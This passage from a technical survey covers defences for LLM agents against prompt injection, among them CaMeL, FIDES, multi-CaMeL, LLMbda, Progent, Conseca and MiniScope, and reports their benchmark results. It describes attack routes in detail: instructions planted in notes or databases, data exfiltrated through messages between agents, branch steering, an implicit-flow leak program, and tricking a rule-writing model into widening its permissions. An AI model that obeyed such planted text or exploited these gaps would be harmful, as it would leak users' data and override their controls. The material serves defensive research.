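Strict intersection seems the right default for general-purpose agents, which rarely need more authority than the task's owner has. The exceptions should be small services with fixed operations, such as a mail service that sends one approved text to one approved address. Someone can read and test the code that checks the text and address. ServiceNow's Record Management agent was a poor candidate for an exception because a language model decided which records to read and change.

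## CaMeL, rules on where data may flow

Bounded Agents has to let the sales-summary orchestrator read records and send mail, and its record of past actions doesn't show whether a message contains the summary or the customer list. Zhou and Zhang point out that access to a document need not include permission to send it. Whether a message may go out depends on where its contents came from and who will receive it.

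Information-flow control keeps this information in a label attached to each value. When a program combines two values, the result gets a label based on both. If the orchestrator copies a customer's phone number into a draft, the restrictions on the number also apply to the draft, and software can check them before the draft leaves the company.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

A secrecy label limits where data may go. The payroll needs one because it must not reach Alice at the partner firm. An integrity label records how far to trust the data. A customer's comment on an order needs one because the comment may be harmless to reveal but should not determine who receives an email.

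Dorothy Denning published the standard theory in 1976, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. In a lattice of labels, some labels rank above others, and any two labels have a lowest label that is at least as high as both, called their join. Data labeled ℓ₁ may flow to a place labeled ℓ₂ only if ℓ₂ is at least as high as ℓ₁, written ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂. A value computed from data labeled ℓ₁ and data labeled ℓ₂ gets the join, ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂. In the simplest case, "secret" ranks above "public", so a report that draws on a public price list and the secret payroll is secret. Wei and Xiong credit this generation of research with the insight that data carries its restrictions forward.

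Office documents need finer labels than "secret" and "public". Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list the people who may read a value and the people who may have written it. For a text that combines x and y,

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y).

If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both. If each group could also write to its file, any of the four people might have influenced the text.

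Costa and colleagues build two policies on these labels. The first allows a consequential action only if trusted data determined it. The second allows a message only if everyone who will receive it may read its contents:

recipients ⊆ readers(contents).

The second policy limits the harm from prompt injection by ensuring that the data goes only to people who were already entitled to it. It doesn't prevent the injection itself, so planted text could still cause an agent to send something.

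### One model plans and another reads

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", is a Google DeepMind design that applies such labels to agents. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* introduced it in 2025. The paper's first author, Edoardo Debenedetti, had earlier built AgentDojo with colleagues. CaMeL's "capabilities" are labels that restrict where data may flow, not the unforgeable references that Hardy and Miller wrote about.

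CaMeL starts from a pattern that Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. One language model may use tools but never sees untrusted text. A second model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that this separation protects the agent's choice of actions but not the data that goes into them, which is why CaMeL adds labels.

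Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Dana the document she requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain its title and her address. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, without having seen the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
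3. When the program needs a fact from the notes, the interpreter gives them to the reading model and asks for a particular kind of value, such as an email address. The answer goes into a variable that the planning model doesn't see.
4. The interpreter records each value's sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and then allows or refuses the call.

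The program might look like this:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = ask_reader("What is Dana's email address?", notes)
title    = ask_reader("Which document did Dana ask for?", notes)
document = read_file(title)
send_email(address, document)
```

Omar also attended the meeting and can edit the notes. If the user has shared the document only with Dana, the labels are:

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
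|---|---|---|
| notes | notes file | user, Dana, Omar |
| address | notes file, reading model | user, Dana, Omar |
| title | notes file, reading model | user, Dana, Omar |
| document | shared drive, and the notes through the title | user, Dana |

A policy that checks permitted readers lets the document go to Dana. Now suppose that Omar plants an instruction in the notes. The result depends on what it asks for:

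- **Deleting the user's files.** The reading model may be persuaded, but it has no tools, and the program contains no call that deletes anything.
- **Sending the document to an outsider.** The reading model may return the outsider's address as Dana's. The interpreter refuses to send the email because the outsider isn't a permitted reader.
- **Sending Dana the payroll.** The reading model may return the payroll's title, and the program will then open the payroll. The interpreter refuses to send it because Dana may not read it.
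- **Sending Dana an old price list.** Dana may read this document, so she receives the wrong one.

Planted text can therefore change the values in the program but can't add a step. Separating the two models is enough to stop the deletion, but stopping the outsider's email also requires a policy.

A stricter policy would require a trusted source for the recipient's address. Nikolaou and colleagues give such a rule for direct messages. In this example, the stricter policy would also block the honest request, because Dana's real address comes from the same notes as a false one would. The program could avoid this by looking up "Dana" in the company directory, since the name came from the user. The notes would then determine only which document to send.

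### What the policies cost

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) discusses the two attacks that succeeded when CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo. In one, the user told the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a document, which the attacker had written. CaMeL's designers do not consider this one of the threats it is meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's automatic check wrongly counted the quotation as obeying the attacker.

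Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the banking tasks, with its policies both on and off. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times without an attack, and planned three runs of each task with each of nine attacks. Some of the attacked runs didn't finish, so the totals differ.

| Policies | Model | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
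| Off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| On | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| On | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The policies stopped a few attacks and roughly halved the number of completed tasks. Separating the two models had already provided most of the protection. In 97 of the 144 pairings, the attack needed steps that a program for the user's task would never contain.

The separation failed in two cases where the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool, so an attacker could use the file to select any of them. CaMeL's protection therefore depends on the planning model writing a narrower program.

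The loss across AgentDojo as a whole is probably less than half. Costa and colleagues classified its tasks by whether an agent has to see some data before it can choose its next step. That was true of 44 per cent of banking tasks and 43 per cent of Slack tasks, but only 10 per cent of travel tasks and 5 per cent of workspace tasks. Banking and Slack are therefore the two hardest settings for a design that plans before it reads. Garby and colleagues cite a test in which CaMeL completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies on.

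### FIDES and selective hiding

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which lets the model choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, as in an ordinary agent. FIDES keeps a label for the conversation so far. If a tool returns something with a stricter label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It shows everything else as usual.

The model can pass a hidden value to another tool without reading it. It can also ask an isolated second model about the value, or open the value and read it. Opening a value raises the label of the whole conversation, so the policies may block later actions. In CaMeL, by contrast, the planning model never sees tool results, even harmless ones.

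Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and averaged five runs. The following percentages are for tasks completed without an attack:

| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without policies, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. No attack succeeded against either design with policies, but 21 succeeded against FIDES without them, about as many as the 20 that succeeded against AgentDojo's tool filter. The policies thus provided the security, and hiding data let the agent complete some tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked.

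The paper emphasises that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies. That comparison is fair, but a company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would probably compare it with the unprotected agent it already has. On that comparison, completion fell from 84 per cent to 50 per cent, averaged equally across the four settings. Better models reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same policies grew to 16 per cent, mainly because o1 was better at using the variables.

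The figure of zero successful attacks also depends on how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it would have to either mark more data as untrusted, which might make more tasks fail, or risk missing a field.

FIDES also takes more computation than an ordinary agent. Each question to the isolated model adds a turn, which uses more time and tokens. Costa and colleagues hadn't optimised this, but they suggested sending several questions at once.

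### Keeping data out of the next planner's instructions

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent calls another, even if both use CaMeL. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the details to an outside email address.

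The database agent and the orchestrator ran the same programs they would have run without the attack. But the orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treats messages from the orchestrator as requests from a trusted user, so it read the planted text and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. He et al. found the same kind of fault in coding tools that launch sub-agents.

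The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each call between agents into two parts:

```
notification_agent(
    message = "Send the content to the recipient on Slack.",
    variables = {"recipient": "Julie", "content": summary}
)
```

The second agent's planning model receives only the message. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so the orchestrator can't paste the summary into it. The variables keep their labels when they pass to the notification agent, so a policy on the applicants' data could still apply there.

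To test multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacked cases on each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and in none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents did so through a message between agents. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks without any defence, so this benchmark can't show how much multi-CaMeL would help such a model against stronger attacks.

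On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL separately in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The researchers ran these tests without data-flow policies because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary. Adding policies would probably lower task completion further, as Garby and colleagues found with CaMeL.

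Some tasks failed because the orchestrator had finalized its program before it received responses from the other agents. If an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it sometimes returned data for similar ones, and the orchestrator continued as if it had received what it requested. Multi-CaMeL also assumes a hierarchy in which each agent has one caller. Agents that write to a shared memory or message one another as equals would need another way to separate instructions from data.

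### Leaks in the tracking, and proofs against them

Labels are easy to get wrong in programs with conditions. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter could miss a leak in a program like this one, where the balance is secret:

```
rich = True
low = True
if balance > threshold:
    low = False
if low:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("outsider@example.com", "rich")
```

When the balance is high, the program sets `low` to false, and CaMeL correctly marks `low` as secret. The program then skips the line that changes `rich`, so CaMeL never updates the label on `rich`. The variable stays true and public, and the email goes out. When the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The outsider therefore learns whether the balance exceeds the threshold, although no secret value appears in the email.

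A second leak came from the loop outside the interpreter that restarts CaMeL after a failed run, because that loop doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked a run can depend on a secret, so someone who could cause repeated runs could learn the secret one bit at a time. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak because it doesn't retry failed runs, but it inherits the first one.

An outsider would find the first leak hard to exploit, because the planning model writes its program before reading the outsider's text. But the leak still means that CaMeL's interpreter can't guarantee to keep secrets from leaking.

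Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a language with such a guarantee. Its interpreter stops a program that would change a public value based on a secret condition, as the third and fourth lines of the example do. They used the proof assistant Lean to check that this protection holds for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a task.

Roughly, the theorem compares two runs that differ only in their secrets. An observer who sees only public results should find the runs indistinguishable, except that a secret may affect whether a run finishes. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the public results in the two runs, let div be the probability that a run doesn't finish, and let Δ be half the total difference between μ and ν. Then

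Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (div(μ) + div(ν)) / 2.

If both runs always finish, the right-hand side is zero and nothing about the secrets can be learned from the public results. If each run fails to finish 2 per cent of the time, the difference is at most 0.02.

The theorem assumes that someone has labelled the data correctly and placed checks on the sensitive tools. The model of the language also treats tools and data sources as parts of the program, a simplification that Garby and colleagues acknowledge.

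FIDES offers a weaker guarantee because it controls direct copying of secrets, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools or their order. For example, an agent might search a public website for a drug only when a patient's file contains a certain diagnosis. The website's owner could guess the diagnosis from the visit, even if the search contained nothing from the file. Costa and colleagues thought preventing such inferences would be too restrictive, because it would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. Their model also leaves out timing and the size of network messages. This seems a reasonable compromise for a company worried mainly about an agent mailing out its files, but it is less suitable where merely revealing that an agent did something would be damaging.

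### Relaxing a label

Labels become stricter as a program combines data, and can become too strict to be useful. Ten files may have no permitted reader in common, for example, so nobody would be allowed to read a summary of them. In tests by Costa and colleagues, the ordinary agent's completion rate on Slack tasks fell from 93.3 to 20 per cent because a single untrusted result made the whole conversation untrusted. Practical systems therefore need exceptions, which either treat untrusted data as trusted (endorsement) or make secret data less restricted (declassification).

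FIDES can make an exception for an answer that can carry only a little information. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice of eight folders at most three. Suppose an agent has to create a calendar event if any recent email asks for a meeting. The isolated model reads the emails and passes the planner only a yes or no, so an instruction planted in an email to forward the mailbox can't reach the planner.

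An attacker can still make the answer false. A wrong folder is a nuisance, but a false yes to "has the manager approved this invoice?" could release a payment. The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of risk by itself. The exception is safest when every possible answer would be acceptable. Costa and colleagues left the exception out of the version they tested on AgentDojo, so their results don't show how many tasks it would recover.

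LLMbda makes endorsement an explicit command, so an auditor can search a program for every use of it. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing data as trusted doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. They also built Randori, an agent written in the language, whose planning model may include endorsements in its program. Randori practises on a simulated account and commits to a program before it sees real outside data.

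On the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 runs with its checks on, while CaMeL completed 18 with its policies on. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can also endorse data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either difference. Removing endorsement lowered Randori's score from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. All these figures are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks.

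Attacks succeeded in two of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs, both on the same pairing. The user asked the agent to pay according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The program endorsed the contents, so the check on the payment tool passed. Without endorsement, the system blocks this attack along with every honest request to pay from a file. A rule about where the data came from can't distinguish honest payment instructions from the attacker's, because both come from the same file.

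### Writing the programs and the policies

A program written in advance has to cover whatever the agent might find. This is manageable for sending a document and much harder for operating a computer through its screen, where any click can produce an unexpected window. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares the programs that planning models wrote for the two kinds of work:

| Average per program | AgentDojo | Computer use |
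|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |
| Branches that depend on a model's answer | 2 | 24 |

Long programs with many branches show that a planner can anticipate a good deal. But each branch that depends on what a model reads gives planted text some influence over the agent's next step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker can't add a new action but can choose among those the planner included, so a program with 24 such branches gives the attacker much more opportunity to do harm than one with two.

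Someone also has to write the policies and assign the labels. Much of this information already exists in a company's sharing settings, and Costa and colleagues needed only three general policies for all of AgentDojo's tools. They treated an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. This is a sensible default, but if someone has shared the email more widely, the system will refuse to send it to people who have already seen it. When a policy blocks a legitimate step, the system can ask the user, or a developer can add an exception.

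CaMeL checks its policies on a tool call only when the program reaches that call. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team whose rules require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. An agent might spend a long time investigating an alert, only to be blocked at the last step because its program never requested approval. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of its possible paths and checks the rule on each path before the program runs. If a path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model and asks for a corrected program. The check can reject a safe program because it assumes that any loop may repeat any number of times. It also can't settle rules that depend on values known only when the program runs, such as whether Dana may read the document named in the notes, so CaMeL still checks those at each call.

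## Progent and MiniScope, permissions derived from the task

Someone has to write CaMeL's policies and the scopes in Bounded Agents. A user who asks an assistant to send Alice the quarterly summary hasn't listed the tables it may read or the addresses it may write to, and the assistant may not know which ones it needs until it has started. Developers can write general rules in advance, but they can't foresee every request, so the rules tend to be too loose for some tasks and too strict for others. Researchers have therefore tried to derive permissions from the task, either by having a language model write them or by calculating them from a list of planned steps.

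Surapani and colleagues list five places where the limits on an agent can be too loose: which tools it can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the call's arguments, the amount of data returned, and what a sub-agent receives. AgentDojo's tool filter controls only which tools the agent can see.

### Rules on tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a small language for rules about tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. The rule also has a priority and a fallback, which determines whether the software responds to a refusal by stopping the agent, asking the user, or returning a message so that the agent can try something else.

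In slightly simplified notation, a policy for the quarterly summary might be:

```
allow  read_records(table, quarter)
       when table == "sales" and quarter == "2026-Q3"

allow  send_email(recipients, subject, body)
       when recipients.length == 1
        and recipients[0] == "alice@partner.example"
       fallback: return "Only Alice may receive the summary."

forbid delete_records(table)
       fallback: stop the agent
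```

Ordinary software around the tools checks every call. It takes the rules for the requested tool, sorts them by priority, puts prohibitions ahead of permissions of equal priority, and applies the first rule whose conditions hold. If none applies, it refuses the call. The agent therefore can't read the payroll, which no rule mentions. A message to Bob also fails, even if it is addressed to Alice as well.

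The policy controls who receives the email but not where its contents came from, so the agent could still paste every sales record it has read into the email to Alice. A data-flow label could prevent this.

Progent also includes a type checker and a tool that warns when two rules for the same tool can apply to the same call. These catch careless mistakes, but they can't determine whether the rules match what the user wanted.

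### Rules written by people and by models

Developers using Progent write the general rules, such as a ban on deleting a hospital's database. A language model can use the user's request and the tool descriptions to write the rules for a particular task, before the agent reads any outside data.

Some rules depend on information that the agent finds during the task. If a user asks a banking agent to pay Apple based on past transactions, the agent has to look up the account number, and the model can then narrow the payment rule to that account. In another example, an agent collecting employees' hobbies from Slack finds a link to someone's blog and needs a new permission to open it. In Progent, the model first decides, without seeing a tool call's result, whether the call could justify changing the rules. If so, it reads the result and rewrites the rules.

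Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer. In Agent Security Bench, unlike in AgentDojo, attackers can add a malicious tool to the agent's set.

| Benchmark | Rules | Successful attacks without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Hand-written for common reading tools, model-written for the rest | 41.2% | 2.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | Model-written | 70.3% | 7.3% |
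| Agent Security Bench | Hand-written | 70.3% | 0% |

The agents completed about as many tasks as they had without Progent. The last row shows zero because the hand-written rules allowed only tools that the developer already trusted, so the attacker's tool could never run. The model had no list of trusted tools, and most of its failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled what the task needed. A person without the list would probably have struggled too.

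On AgentDojo, GPT-4o's initial rules alone cut successful attacks to 3.8 per cent. Updating the rules mattered most on Slack tasks, where the completion rate rose from 61.9 to 90.5 per cent. This fits the finding by Costa and colleagues that an agent often can't plan those tasks in advance. In the banking setting, updates reduced successful attacks from 9.7 to 2.8 per cent. Four other models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3, gained little from updates and let through substantially more attacks.

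Progent increased the average task time from 4.50 to 13.25 seconds, and most of the delay came from the model that writes the rules. Writing the first set of rules took 1.55 seconds and updating them took 7.20, while checking the calls took only 0.002.

### When the rule-writer is misled

If planted text causes the model to write a bad rule, the software will enforce that rule as reliably as a good one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent may relax its restrictions when it updates them in response to hostile tool results.

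Shi and colleagues tried this by adding instructions about the rules to AgentDojo's attacks. The attacks' overall success rate rose to no more than 4.0 per cent, which they took as evidence that Progent was robust. But in the banking setting, a generic request to permit more tools raised the rate from 2.8 to 12.5 per cent, which would matter much more to a bank than the overall rate.

Zhou and Zhang report that a later version of Progent requires approval before an update can widen the rules. This requirement is sensible because a misled model that can only narrow the rules may block useful work, but it can't give an attacker new authority.

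Another defence is to keep hostile text away from the model that writes the rules. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) do this in Conseca, a system they built at Google and describe in *Contextual Agent Security*. The rule-writing model receives only the user's request, the tools' documentation and information the developer has marked as trusted, such as usernames and email addresses. The agent can still read everything, unlike CaMeL's planning model.

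In one example, Alice asks an agent to read her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The model's rules let the agent send mail from Alice to addresses at her company if the subject contains "urgent", and forbid it to delete mail. Each rule includes a written reason so that people can audit it. Here the reason for the sending rule is stricter than the rule itself, because it requires the recipient to be on the list of users from work, while the rule accepts any address at the company's domain. The agent also writes the subject line, so requiring the word "urgent" doesn't ensure that the original message was urgent.

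Tsai and Bagdasarian tried four arrangements on 20 office tasks and averaged five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14.0 |
| Fixed, with everything allowed except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| Fixed, with no changes allowed | 0.0 |

The test also included a planted email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to an employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This evidence is preliminary because it covers only 20 tasks and one planted email, but it suggests that rules adapted to the task can stop more than a fixed ban on deletion can, with little added downside.

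The restriction on what the rule-writer reads also makes the rule-writer less useful. If a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the rule-writer can't read the email to determine which actions to allow. Trusting more information makes the rules more precise but gives attackers more places to plant text. For example, the prototype trusts file names, which could be a mistake if the agent saves attachments under names that strangers chose.

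### Finding the smallest set of permissions for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) chooses permissions by calculation, not with a model. It starts from the OAuth scopes that services already publish. Each scope permits certain methods, which are single operations such as reading a calendar event. If scope b permits everything that scope a permits and more, MiniScope places a below b.

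The ranking doesn't always match the scopes' names. In Google Calendar, the general scope for reading events ranks below the scopes for reading public events and the user's own events, because those two permit more methods. Broad and narrow scopes also overlap. An agent can get permission for 24 of the calendar's 37 methods through more than one scope, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the best combination.

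The agent submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make. For each call i, let Pᵢ be the set of scopes that permit it. Let c(v) be the number of methods that scope v permits, and let xᵥ be 1 if the solver chooses v and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises

Σᵥ c(v) xᵥ,

subject to Σ xᵥ ≥ 1 over the scopes v in Pᵢ, for every call i.

Suppose a plan needs to read an event and a calendar's name. Scope E permits the first call and has five methods in all, scope C permits the second and has three, and scope R permits both and has 12. The solver chooses E and C because their methods add up to 8, fewer than R's 12. The formula is slightly crude because it counts shared methods twice. If E and C had two methods in common and R had seven methods, the solver would choose R, even though E and C together would permit only six.

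MiniScope includes in its selection any scopes the user has already granted and asks the user to approve any others. It holds the user's real credentials, gives the agent a session token, and checks each call before forwarding it. If an email contains an instruction to delete the message and the agent adds that step to its plan, the new plan needs broader access to Gmail, and the user gets an unexpected approval request.

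However, permission to send mail lets the agent write to anyone, so MiniScope, unlike the Progent policy, wouldn't stop it from sending Alice's summary to Bob. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MiniScope could also read the recipient from the plan and limit the permission to that recipient. They left this out because approving such detailed limits could overwhelm users.

The researchers tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They also gave five models the same plans and asked each to choose the scopes. MiniScope's own answer served as the standard, so no model could outscore it. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash met that standard 70 to 83 per cent of the time, and two open models did so 20 to 34 per cent of the time. The size of the errors is more informative. On tasks that involved several applications,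 GPT-5's choices permitted 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, and Qwen3's permitted 2.19 times as many. MiniScope added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the permissions that connectors for ChatGPT and Claude requested with the minimum for the actions they offered. They found six that asked for too much:

| Connector | Methods permitted | Methods under the minimum |
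|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's connectors for Gmail and Google Calendar offered only read actions but requested scopes that also permitted changing and deleting emails and events. The companies may have changed these settings since December 2025. Either way, a customer can run the same check on any connector whose scopes and actions are public, without waiting for an incident to show what a token permits.

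### When there is no smallest set

MiniScope's cost formula returns an answer even when two sets of permissions differ in ways that a single number can't rank. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) looked for such cases in the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Xu called a sufficient grant minimal if no other sufficient grant permitted only part of what it permitted.

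Between 29.8 and 33.3 per cent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, had at least two minimal grants, compared with 3.2 per cent for Google. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the shares may be higher or lower for agents doing ordinary work.

For example, either of two Google scopes lets an agent read the details of projects in BigQuery, a data analysis service. One, `bigquery`, permits 286 methods across 10 services, including writing to BigQuery. The other, `cloud-platform.read-only`, permits 565 read-only methods across 27 services. A solver that minimizes the number of methods would choose `bigquery`, giving write access to a task that only reads. A company worried about damage would prefer the read-only scope, while one worried about leaks might prefer `bigquery`.

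Having models choose from a list doesn't remove the difficulty. Xu gave six frontier models lists of minimal and larger grants, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0 per cent of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1 per cent, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk: the number of operations, the number of writes, the services reached and the administrative powers. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

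### Authority for a single run

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network and security company Cloudflare, proposes issuing authority for one run of one task. Somebody writes a template for each kind of task, such as a nightly reconciliation that may read three tables and post to one channel. When a run starts, software computes what the template, the person or system that started the run, and the agent's service all permit, then applies the data owner's rules. The result is the most that run may do, and the credential expires no later than the run ends.

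Unlike Progent's rules, the ceiling can't rise while the task is running, though it can fall. If the agent requests protected data, the software can remove the agent's access to outside destinations before releasing the data. An agent that needs a removed permission has to start a new, separately authorised task. Protected data keeps its classification when it enters that task, unless someone authorised has lowered it, so the agent can't easily get round the restriction by restarting.

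If many successful runs never use a permission, the software suggests removing it from the template. If refusals keep causing legitimate work to fail, it suggests adding a permission. A person decides whether to accept each change, which applies only to future runs. Silverlock warns that an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looked routine, and that an unused permission might be needed for a rare recovery.

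This arrangement suits recurring work. A new request has no template, so somebody has to write one or the agent has to wait. The paper describes a reference architecture and reports no tests.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a ceiling to coding agents without a ready-made template. An orchestrator predicts what the task will need before it sees any repository text or tool output, and ordinary software turns the prediction into a ceiling for the whole task. When the orchestrator later delegates a job, it proposes a grant for the sub-agent, but the sub-agent can only receive authority within the ceiling. Text planted in the repository can therefore influence how the orchestrator divides authority but can't increase the total.

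### Choosing the plan first

MiniScope calculates permissions for a plan the agent has already chosen. Zhou and Zhang want the agent to first look for an adequate plan π whose permissions lie within the current grant (A(π) ⊆ G).

For their local and hosted ways of preparing the report, the permissions might compare as follows:

| Permission | In the grant | Local plan | Hosted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
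| Read the approved sales records | yes | needed | needed |
| Read the full customer dataset | no | – | needed |
| Upload data to an outside analysis service | no | – | needed |
| Write the draft | yes | needed | needed |
| Send the summary to Alice | yes | needed | needed |

The local plan meets the condition. The hosted plan doesn't, because it needs two permissions outside the grant, reading the full dataset and uploading data, which make up A(π) \ G. If the agent proposes only the hosted plan, MiniScope will correctly find the smallest scopes that cover it and ask the user to approve them. The user then sees a request for the customer dataset but isn't told that the agent could write an equally good report without it.

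The planner should therefore compare the alternatives before anyone calculates scopes. If no adequate plan fits the grant, Zhou and Zhang suggest asking for a specific extension, offering a reduced result or asking the user to clarify the goal. They also mention two designs that bring permissions into planning. Parkinson and colleagues propose showing the planner the drawbacks of each permission, and a system called Prudentia guides the planner with policies and labels on data.

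Software can check whether a plan's permissions lie within the grant, but judging whether the plan is good enough usually takes a model or a person. A careless or misled planner could reject every plan within the grant as inadequate and then request more access. Even a careful planner could miss a suitable plan. A request for a wider grant should probably include the plans the agent rejected and its reasons, so the user can disagree.

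### Looking before choosing

The local plan might work only if the approved records contain regional totals, and the orchestrator needs some access to check. Progent's updates deal with such discoveries one tool call at a time.

Zhou and Zhang propose authorising exploration separately, since choosing a plan may take less access than carrying it out. For the quarterly summary, this could work in three steps:

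1. The analyst lets the orchestrator list the tables, column headings and date ranges in the record store. It can't read the records themselves or send anything.
2. The orchestrator uses what it has found to propose plans, and software compares each plan's permissions with the analyst's grant.
3. The orchestrator carries out an adequate plan that fits. If it has found none, it asks for the missing permission in a separate request.

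The first step still carries some risk. A table's name can reveal a planned round of redundancies, and a heading can contain planted text. The orchestrator also retains the information it read after the exploration permission expires, so the limits on sending have to cover that information too.

Staging helps less when the agent has to read everything before it can plan, as with the request to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. Here, Zhou and Zhang suggest that a user could agree in advance to let the agent follow the manager's instructions within a limited set of actions. The user might allow the agent to schedule meetings and draft replies but not to pay invoices. Software can enforce that limit whatever the email contains.

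## Human approval as a permission check

Many designs that derive permissions from a task still need a person's approval at some point. MiniScope asks the user to approve new scopes, the later version of Progent requires approval before it widens its rules, and in the sales-summary system the mail service holds a message until an approver makes an entry in the register. In each case the person works as a service, because software sends them a request, waits for an answer and acts on it. A designer therefore has to decide what other services may ask of the person and how much authority the answer carries.

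A system should limit the requests its services send to a human approver, because each request takes up the approver's attention and reveals whatever it contains. The approver in the sales-summary system may read the draft but not the payroll, so no service should be able to paste payroll figures into an approval request. The system should also limit what an approver can authorise, because nobody has permission to authorise everything. Surapani and colleagues treat the human user as the source of legitimate authority in a system of agents, but add that a user might request something the operator's policy prohibits.

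### The choices in a permission prompt

Coding agents provide the most evidence on how approval works in practice. They edit files and run commands on a developer's machine, and many of these actions trigger a permission prompt. The usual choices differ in how large a grant they create:

- **Ask every time.** Each approval covers one action.
- **Allow for the session.** The approval also covers similar actions until the session ends.
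- **Allow always.** The approval becomes a standing rule.
- **Run in an isolated environment.** A sandbox limits which files and networks the agent can reach, so the agent needs fewer prompts.

Most tools also let the user turn off the checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the sandbox as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

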